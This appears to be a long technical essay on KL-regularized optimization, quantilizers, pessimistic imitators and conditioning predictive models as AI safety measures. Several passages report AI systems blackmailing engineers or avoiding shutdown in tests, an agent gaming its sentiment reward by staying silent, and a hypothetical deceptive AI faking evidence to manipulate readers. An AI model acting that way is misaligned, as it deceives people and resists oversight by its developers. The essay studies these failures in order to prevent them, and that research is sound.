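Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem for a KL limit and don't analyse quantilizers. But the fifth step of the proof bounds the density ratio of the score-maximizing policy, the quantity a quantilizer caps. One can therefore infer that a quantilizer over whole policies is exposed to the same problem if q is small enough.

The score-maximizing policy has a density ratio of at most 2^Δ relative to the imitator, so the quantilizer's cap of 1/q allows that policy if q is 2^(−Δ) or less. By Taylor's optimality theorem, the quantilizer has the highest average score of any distribution within the cap, so it then scores at least as well as the score-maximizing policy. If every policy with a nearly maximal score is dangerous, so is the quantilizer.

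With Δ = 30, this happens once q is below about one in a billion. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer can make the switch at most 100 times as likely as the imitator does. If the imitator gives the switch the minimum weight of 2^(−30), its probability rises to at most about one in ten million. A moderate q therefore gives substantial protection against this failure. Quantilizing each action separately gives much less, since five steps at q = 0.01 already allow a density ratio of ten billion.

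Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance can make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions with the highest expected score become more likely, even if the base is the trusted policy itself. A limit of 0.1 would let an output's probability rise from one in a million to about 10%. KL divergence at least increases more when the output made common was rarer to begin with.

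### A test with a language model

To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without chat training, which also wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

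They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a good setting. A weak penalty had little effect once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, and a penalty strong enough to stop that kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a network that could never exceed a total KL budget for the episode, which was 10 nats in four training runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

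The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns fit more replies into the episode. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher said nothing and also switched from double to single spacing to fit in still more turns. A limit of 10 nats was too small for it to change the spacing or always get empty replies, but it used most of the 10 nats to move toward silence.

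GPT-3.5-turbo, which was not used in the training, then compared pairs of transcripts. It chose the base over the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons, the base over the 20-nat agent in 88.7%, and the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. It also judged the base more complex and less predictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of comparisons.

If a behaviour appears in one in 22,000 of the base model's episodes, a policy that always shows it is about 10 nats from the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, although it stayed within 10 nats of the base model.

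That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the second divergence. Mixtral learned from a broad body of text rather than from a trusted group of teachers, and blank turns in that text may be more common than the paper assumes. The reward was also poor, so even a perfect imitation might have led to bad teaching. A cleaner test would use one model as the trusted policy and train a second to imitate it, so that researchers could measure both divergences.

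The experiment shows that an optimizer can push a language model into simple and unhelpful behaviour with little KL divergence from the base model. It doesn't test whether the highest-scoring policies are simple in general, because silence is simple whatever the reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) make the same claims in the abstract of the later conference version.

### Total and per-token divergence

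Staying silent adds little to the KL divergence from the base, because most of the increase comes from the first few empty turns. After those, the base itself predicts more empty turns, so continuing adds almost nothing. The policy in the theorem follows the same pattern, with most of its divergence coming from the switch and little afterwards.

An average per token therefore hides the change. A switch that adds 10 nats in total averages 0.039 nats per token over 256 tokens and 0.001 over 10,000. The agent may have spent nearly all of the longer episode in the new behaviour, even though the lower average looks much safer.

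Cohen and colleagues checked this by retraining their agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the budget per token. The teacher's empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although a smaller budget per token might be expected to make the behaviour more normal. Cohen and colleagues recommend that engineers watch the total KL divergence.

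A fixed limit on total KL is hard to meet in long tasks. Harmless changes, such as a more polite style, may add a little KL in every sentence, so the total grows with length even if nothing has gone wrong. Raising the limit to allow for this also lets the optimizer use more KL on a single switch.

A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool an image classifier. The commenter suggests penalizing unusual behaviour at several scales, for instance in a summary of the conversation as well as in its tokens. The summary "neither person said anything" might well look abnormal. But this method would require a trustworthy model of normal summaries, and nobody has tested it here.

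Limits on each training update can fail in a similar way. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on robot models, gives an example in which the policy's divergence from the original grows with the square of the number of updates. In that example, ten updates of 0.5 nats each move the policy 50 nats from where it started.

### From ideal predictors to neural networks

The obvious objection is that language models don't learn by Solomonoff induction, which can't be computed exactly and keeps a weight for every program. A network might extend the demonstrators' ordinary behaviour to new situations and give almost no probability to a sudden switch.

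Cohen and colleagues accept that this is the main limitation of their negative result. They reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone who expects better predictors to solve the problem. They also cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who argues that neural networks generalize well because they roughly share Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

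Putting numbers on Δ strengthens the objection. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of the code as small: a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even if it took only 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, far above the budgets in their experiment. For a quantilizer, that limit corresponds to a q of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The theorem alone is therefore no reason to expect a dangerous switch at ordinary settings.

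Real networks can also do worse than the ideal. A standard language model gives every token some probability, and its errors in unfamiliar situations may be much larger than a perfect reasoner's. It may also need very few extra bits to switch to a behaviour it has already learned from its training data. The calculation of (p + ε)/q and the failure of the triangle inequality apply to any imitator, not just one that uses Solomonoff induction. For present systems, ordinary imitation error seems the more pressing problem, and the theorem is mainly a reason to doubt that better prediction will remove it.

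### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using a base that never overestimates how likely the demonstrators are to take an action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator what to do.

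Suppose two models of the consultants remain plausible:

| Draft | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Sharp | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Contains a hidden note | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ask the consultants | – | – | 0.10 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the two models equal weight would hide a note 5% of the time, while the pessimistic imitator never hides one because Model A assigns that action zero probability.

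A parameter α controls how many models stay in the set. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true model, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

As long as it does, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do, so any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrators. Limiting the first therefore limits the second, which an ordinary imitator can't guarantee. If the demonstrators would never do something, every policy with a finite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator avoids it too.

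The same inequality would restore the quantilizer's guarantee, although the paper doesn't discuss this. The quantilizer would give an output at most 1/q times the imitator's probability. Since the imitator's probability is at most the trusted policy's, the bound of k/q would hold. The agent would have to be able to ask for help when too little probability was left for acting.

The requests for help become rarer over time. Over an infinite lifetime, the expected sum of the cubes of the request probabilities is finite. In a toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the imitator starts with about half a million models of her. Over 32,768 time steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left the agency in any of the 20 runs.

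The toy result is far better than the theory guarantees. The experiment used α = 10⁻¹⁴, and the bound grows with 1/α³. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 10⁵⁰, which is far too large to be useful for 32,768 steps. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* also proves that events which are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, but the bound on the imitator's probability shrinks very slowly as the demonstrator's probability falls.

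A more basic obstacle is that the true demonstrator must be among the models, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. Choosing α also requires estimating the true model's prior weight, and there is no general way to do that. The exact method is computationally intractable as well. A handful of trained networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. Networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

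Caution also limits what the agent can achieve. One commenter on the LessWrong post objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another argues that rewards can extend further than examples of behaviour, because a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method might hold back superhuman ability, and aim for performance that is decently superhuman without being catastrophic. This seems a reasonable trade-off for high-stakes tasks, provided that a human is available to answer and knows what to do.

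### More practical forms of caution

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a version that can be run on existing models. The designer believes that at least s of several models are safe but doesn't know which. The program draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model assigns to it. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it returns nothing.

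The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of unsafe, even if the other models are malicious. In a small test, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did so on 30 prompts. At R = 1 it returned no picture for 37% of the prompts, while at R = 4 it returned one for every prompt. But the unsafe source was unusually easy to catch because it assigned its own pictures a probability of one.

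The main difficulty is that two harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, in which case the program rarely accepts anything. It works better for short answers with few possibilities. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that the method's security weakens sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes a version that identifies and excludes them.

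*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent should ask a mentor for help. It replaces Bayesian inference with the assumption that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks ever more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. If the policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both fall to zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that also seek reward.

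A separate check on the agent's actions can also be pessimistic. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that looks for a plausible theory of the world that predicts a high chance of harm from an action, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. With enough independent data, the chosen theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This again requires the true theory to be among those considered, and someone has to supply data about harm.

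Another option is to make the score pessimistic and leave the base unchanged. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one, despite moving far from the base. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that penalizing unfamiliar answers improves on best-of-N, but only in a simplified model that it describes as unrealistic. If the score were pessimistic everywhere, errors in the base would matter much less. But the reward model is also learned from data, so it can be wrong about unprecedented situations for the same reason an imitator can.

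## What a rare condition selects in a learned model

Most language models learn to predict a huge body of text by authors of all kinds, now including AI systems, rather than to imitate a trusted group. Conditioning such a model on a rare result can change which kind of author it predicts. Asking for a score beyond any in the training data, or repeatedly retraining the model on its own best outputs, can also loosen or remove the 1/q cap.

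### A hidden author

Suppose that people wrote 99.9% of the texts a model learned from, and capable AI systems wrote the other 0.1%. The founder asks for a plan that solves a very hard engineering problem. Human authors solve it one time in a million and AI authors half the time. The share of all texts that succeed is then:

- by human authors: 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.000001
- by AI authors: 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

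AI authors account for 0.0005/0.000501, or about 99.8%, of the successes. A perfect predictor conditioned on success will therefore almost always output what an AI would have written.

This is consistent with the cost bound. Here q is about 0.0005, which caps density ratios at about 2,000, and AI authorship has become 998 times as likely. But the designer has little reason to trust the texts that the condition selects, because anyone who reads 1,000 random outputs will find about one in the style of an AI, and that one may look harmless.

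The effect depends on how hard the task is for people. The table keeps the AI authors' success rate at one half.

| Chance that a human author succeeds | Share of all texts that succeed | AI share of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 83% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 99.8% |

A designer who draws until something passes could notice that a one-in-a-million task took only 2,000 draws. That requires knowing how rarely people succeed.

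Exponential tilting doesn't help, because with a pass/fail score it leaves the mix of authors among the successes unchanged. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the AI share to about 5%, but about 95% of its outputs fail the task.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes this trade-off more generally. A single draw from a model of good people is only as capable as a random good person, who is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Selecting from many draws might produce work by a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life, or by a deceptive AI posing as one. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base to the extent that it is more powerful.

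The trade can still be worthwhile, as it is for the founder at q = 0.4. Jermyn's argument is more persuasive for tasks that people almost never manage.

A commenter on the essay replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, and that an unsafe training distribution matters more than the filtering. The example supports the second point. If people had written every text, meeting the same condition would still take a million draws, but the selected texts would come only from unusually able or lucky people.

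### Predicting what an AI would write

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers what happens if the predicted AI author is hostile, though an AI author isn't harmful in itself. The paper compares the problem to conditioning on an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would have been leading grandmasters, but by 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a computer.

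Suppose researchers ask a model to predict a complete solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, given that one appears within a year. People are very unlikely to produce one that soon, so the most likely explanation may be that a deceptive AI wrote the text to manipulate its readers. The model could predict this even if it wasn't superintelligent and its training data included no such AI. Its rough prediction of what a hostile AI would write might still be dangerous to follow.

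Hubinger and colleagues also identify a limit on what careful prompting can achieve. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a hostile AI already existing that can fake any observation. If the requested condition has probability c of occurring without being faked, the chance that the AI faked it is roughly 0.0001/(0.0001 + c). That is 1% when c is one in 100, 50% when it is one in 10,000 and 99% when it is one in a million.

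This limit weakens one of their proposed remedies, which is to add a condition that makes powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys the world's chip factories. The disaster makes it less likely that someone builds a hostile AI later. But if the disaster has a one-in-100 chance and is independent of a one-in-10,000 result, the chance of both is one in a million. The chance that an existing AI is faking the evidence then rises from 50% to 99%.

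The other remedies have costs too:

- **Use only older data:** text from before capable AI is safer to predict, but the model then can't learn from anything newer.
- **Remove AI-written text:** the filter has to catch nearly everything, and a hostile AI could still persuade people to write what it wants.
- **Split the task:** several smaller requests are each more plausible for people to fulfil. But if each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of selecting a deceptive AI, the designer should expect one in about 1,000 requests. Feeding one answer into the next request makes the combined condition less likely again.
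- **Ask for less:** the designer tries conditions in order of decreasing likelihood and stops when the answers no longer improve.

The last remedy is the most convincing because it avoids risk that brings no benefit. It amounts to choosing the largest q that still completes the task. Hubinger and colleagues accepted that conditioning can't safely produce work beyond what any conceivable group of people could do. They considered conditioning the safest known way to get work within that limit from a predictive model.

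### How text about AI shapes the prediction

If a condition selects an AI author, that author's behaviour depends partly on how the training text describes AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers.

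Two of the models were trained on extra synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training text and described AIs in situations like those in some of the test questions. The other questions had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
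| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The improvement from the documents about well-behaved AIs lasted through later training as a chat assistant. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had seen more misaligned AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one after the same chat training, so training on such examples does not always make an assistant more misaligned.

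The models were small and answered two-option questions, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per mixture. Their findings also concern a role set by a prompt, whereas conditioning on a rare result might select a different kind of AI author.

Anthropic reports something similar in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returns to a test in which AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude takes such a prompt for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and then falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do.

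Anthropic's remedy included stories in which AI characters in similar situations behave well and explain why. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Claude Opus 4 had a blackmail rate of 96%, although Silicon Canals points out that this figure came from one constructed scenario. The new stories also resemble the test, so a score of zero is weaker evidence of how the models behave in unfamiliar situations. Silicon Canals adds that the researchers favoured the explanation that gaps in safety training let the pretrained behaviour re-emerge.

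### Asking for a score beyond the data

Conditioning on a score requires examples that reached it. If none of the founder's labelled drafts scores above 9, the conditional distribution for a score of 10 is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero. Rejection sampling would make the problem obvious by never accepting a draft, but a network that takes the desired score as an input will produce one anyway. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an "extrapolation request" and notes that the training objective doesn't constrain the result.

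The quantilizer's cap no longer applies either. If none of 10,000 recorded attempts reached a score, the designer can be 95% confident only that fewer than three in 10,000 would reach it. Even perfect conditioning would then allow density ratios above 3,300, and the ratio has no upper limit if the network extrapolates.

Extrapolation sometimes works, but it isn't guaranteed to, even in a simple environment without randomness. *Decision Transformer* (2021) reports that its agents' returns closely followed the returns requested, and that in some Atari games, such as Seaquest, requesting more than the best recorded return produced better play.

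*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a two-step example. The best plan takes the second of two actions at both steps and earns 2 points, but no recorded attempt does so. The records contain two kinds of attempt that earn 1 point, and these start with different actions. When conditioned on 2 points, the model imitates the 1-point attempts, whose return is the closest to 2. Both first actions are equally common among those attempts, so the model picks the wrong one half the time.

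Designers therefore want a target that is both high and present in the data. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) points out that a target fixed in advance can't adequately be both. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) finds a similar obstacle when the model learns from new attempts. Most recorded returns are low, so the model has little basis for acting on a high target and may fail to improve.

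An agent can also reach situations unlike those in its training data partway through a task. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) used a separate network, which predicted what would happen next, to monitor an agent in a maze. The network's errors rose during the attempt and stayed high for long stretches, which suggests that the agent had reached such situations. The agent had no built-in way to detect this.

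Conditioning on successes that appear in the data is much more cautious. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) finds that it can be too cautious, because it hardly changes the policy when the agent's actions have little influence on success.

The score may also be an extrapolation. In 2019, David Brookes and colleagues addressed this problem in protein design with a method called conditioning by adaptive sampling. Their model for predicting a useful property was unreliable on unfamiliar proteins, so they looked for proteins that had a high predicted value and were also plausible under a generative model. Few samples met a high threshold at first, so they raised the threshold in stages and retrained the generative model at each stage.

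### When the base moves

Repeatedly retraining a model on its own best outputs multiplies the caps, just as repeated best-of-2 does. If each round learns perfectly from the top 10% of the previous model's outputs, k rounds allow a density ratio of up to 10ᵏ relative to the original model, or one million after six rounds.

In the hidden-author example, the AI share of the output rises from 0.1% to about 0.5% after one round, then to 5%, 50% and 99.8%. Someone who compared each model only with the previous one would never see more than a tenfold change.

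New imitation errors grow in the same way. Suppose each retraining adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a disastrous output, and these outputs score well. Selection multiplies the chance of earlier errors by ten in every round, so the total chance of disaster can reach 11% after four rounds and 100% after five.

To correct for the moving base, Brookes and colleagues weighted each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the current one. This reduced the influence of samples that had become common only through retraining, so the target remained the original model conditioned on a high score. The correction becomes harder as the two models diverge, because a few samples then receive most of the total weight.

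Sam Marks's *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* proposes changing the base distribution slowly, with the aim of exceeding the best human performance. The model first learns from human attempts, then makes its own, which are added to the training data. The designer's target is the 95th percentile of that data, so it shifts as the model's attempts are added.

Marks offers three reasons why this might be safer than ordinary reinforcement learning. First, human demonstrations reflect values that the score omits, such as not knocking over vases. Second, exploration starts from small variations on human behaviour. Third, a new trick should take many rounds to become common, so people would have time to notice it and give negative feedback. Marks presents these arguments as tentative and accepts that, after enough training, breaking vases could become normal for the model.

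One commenter doubts that the change would be slow, because a capable model that comes across a single enormous reward might revise its view of what is possible and start exploiting the flaw at once. Marks replies that the model learns to imitate its recorded attempts. If only one of the last 10,000 attempts cheated, the top 5% contains that attempt and 499 that didn't cheat, so a model that always cheated would predict them badly.

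Marks is right about the first step if the model fits its records well, but the cheating then spreads quickly. If each batch of 10,000 attempts replaces the previous one, cheating makes up 0.2% of the next batch, then 4%, 80% and 100% of the batches after that. People would have about 20 cases to catch in the first of these batches and 400 in the second.

Marks also suggests keeping a fixed share of human data, for example 50%. At 50%, cheating still rises from 0.2% of new attempts to 2%, then 20%, then 100%, because the model's own attempts can fill the whole top 5%. The density ratio relative to the human data stays bounded over repeated rounds only if the human share is greater than 1 − q. With 98% human data and q = 0.05, nothing can ever become more than about 33 times as likely as in the human data. But such a large human share limits how much the model can improve.

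Engineers also change the base in KL-regularized training. ProRL, a 2025 recipe from Nvidia for long reinforcement learning runs, periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, because the KL penalty can otherwise dominate and stall progress. The replacement also makes the reported divergence look small, since it is measured from the latest reference. After five rounds at β = 10, the founder's model would be only 0.02 nats from its latest reference but 0.50 nats from the original.

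### Staying close without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues use experiments to support their theorem about staying close to the starting model. They compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies fixed examples. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure. When both methods performed similarly on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

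The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in a small experiment with handwritten digits and 71% in the language models. In the digit experiment, supervised training on the correct answers closest to the original model's answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that the distribution a model learns matters more for forgetting than the training algorithm.

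Reinforcement learning stayed close to the base model because it trained on the model's own current outputs. In a comparison of four methods on the science questions, the two that did this moved less from the base, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* reaches the same conclusion. It found that examples from the initial model alone weren't enough to prevent forgetting, but refreshing the examples during training greatly reduced it.

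This is good evidence that engineers may not need a KL penalty to preserve a model's existing skills, but weaker evidence about safety, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with standard benchmarks, which wouldn't reveal a rare harmful behaviour. The divergence that best predicted forgetting is also an average over the original model's outputs, so a new behaviour that the original never showed hardly affects it. The researchers also don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

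Their theorem also does not replace a cap or a trusted base. The closest policy to the base that always passes is the base conditioned on passing. In the hidden-author example, that policy is 7.6 nats from the base and writes as an AI 99.8% of the time. A policy that always passed and wrote only as a human would be 13.8 nats away, so staying close to the base favours the AI author.
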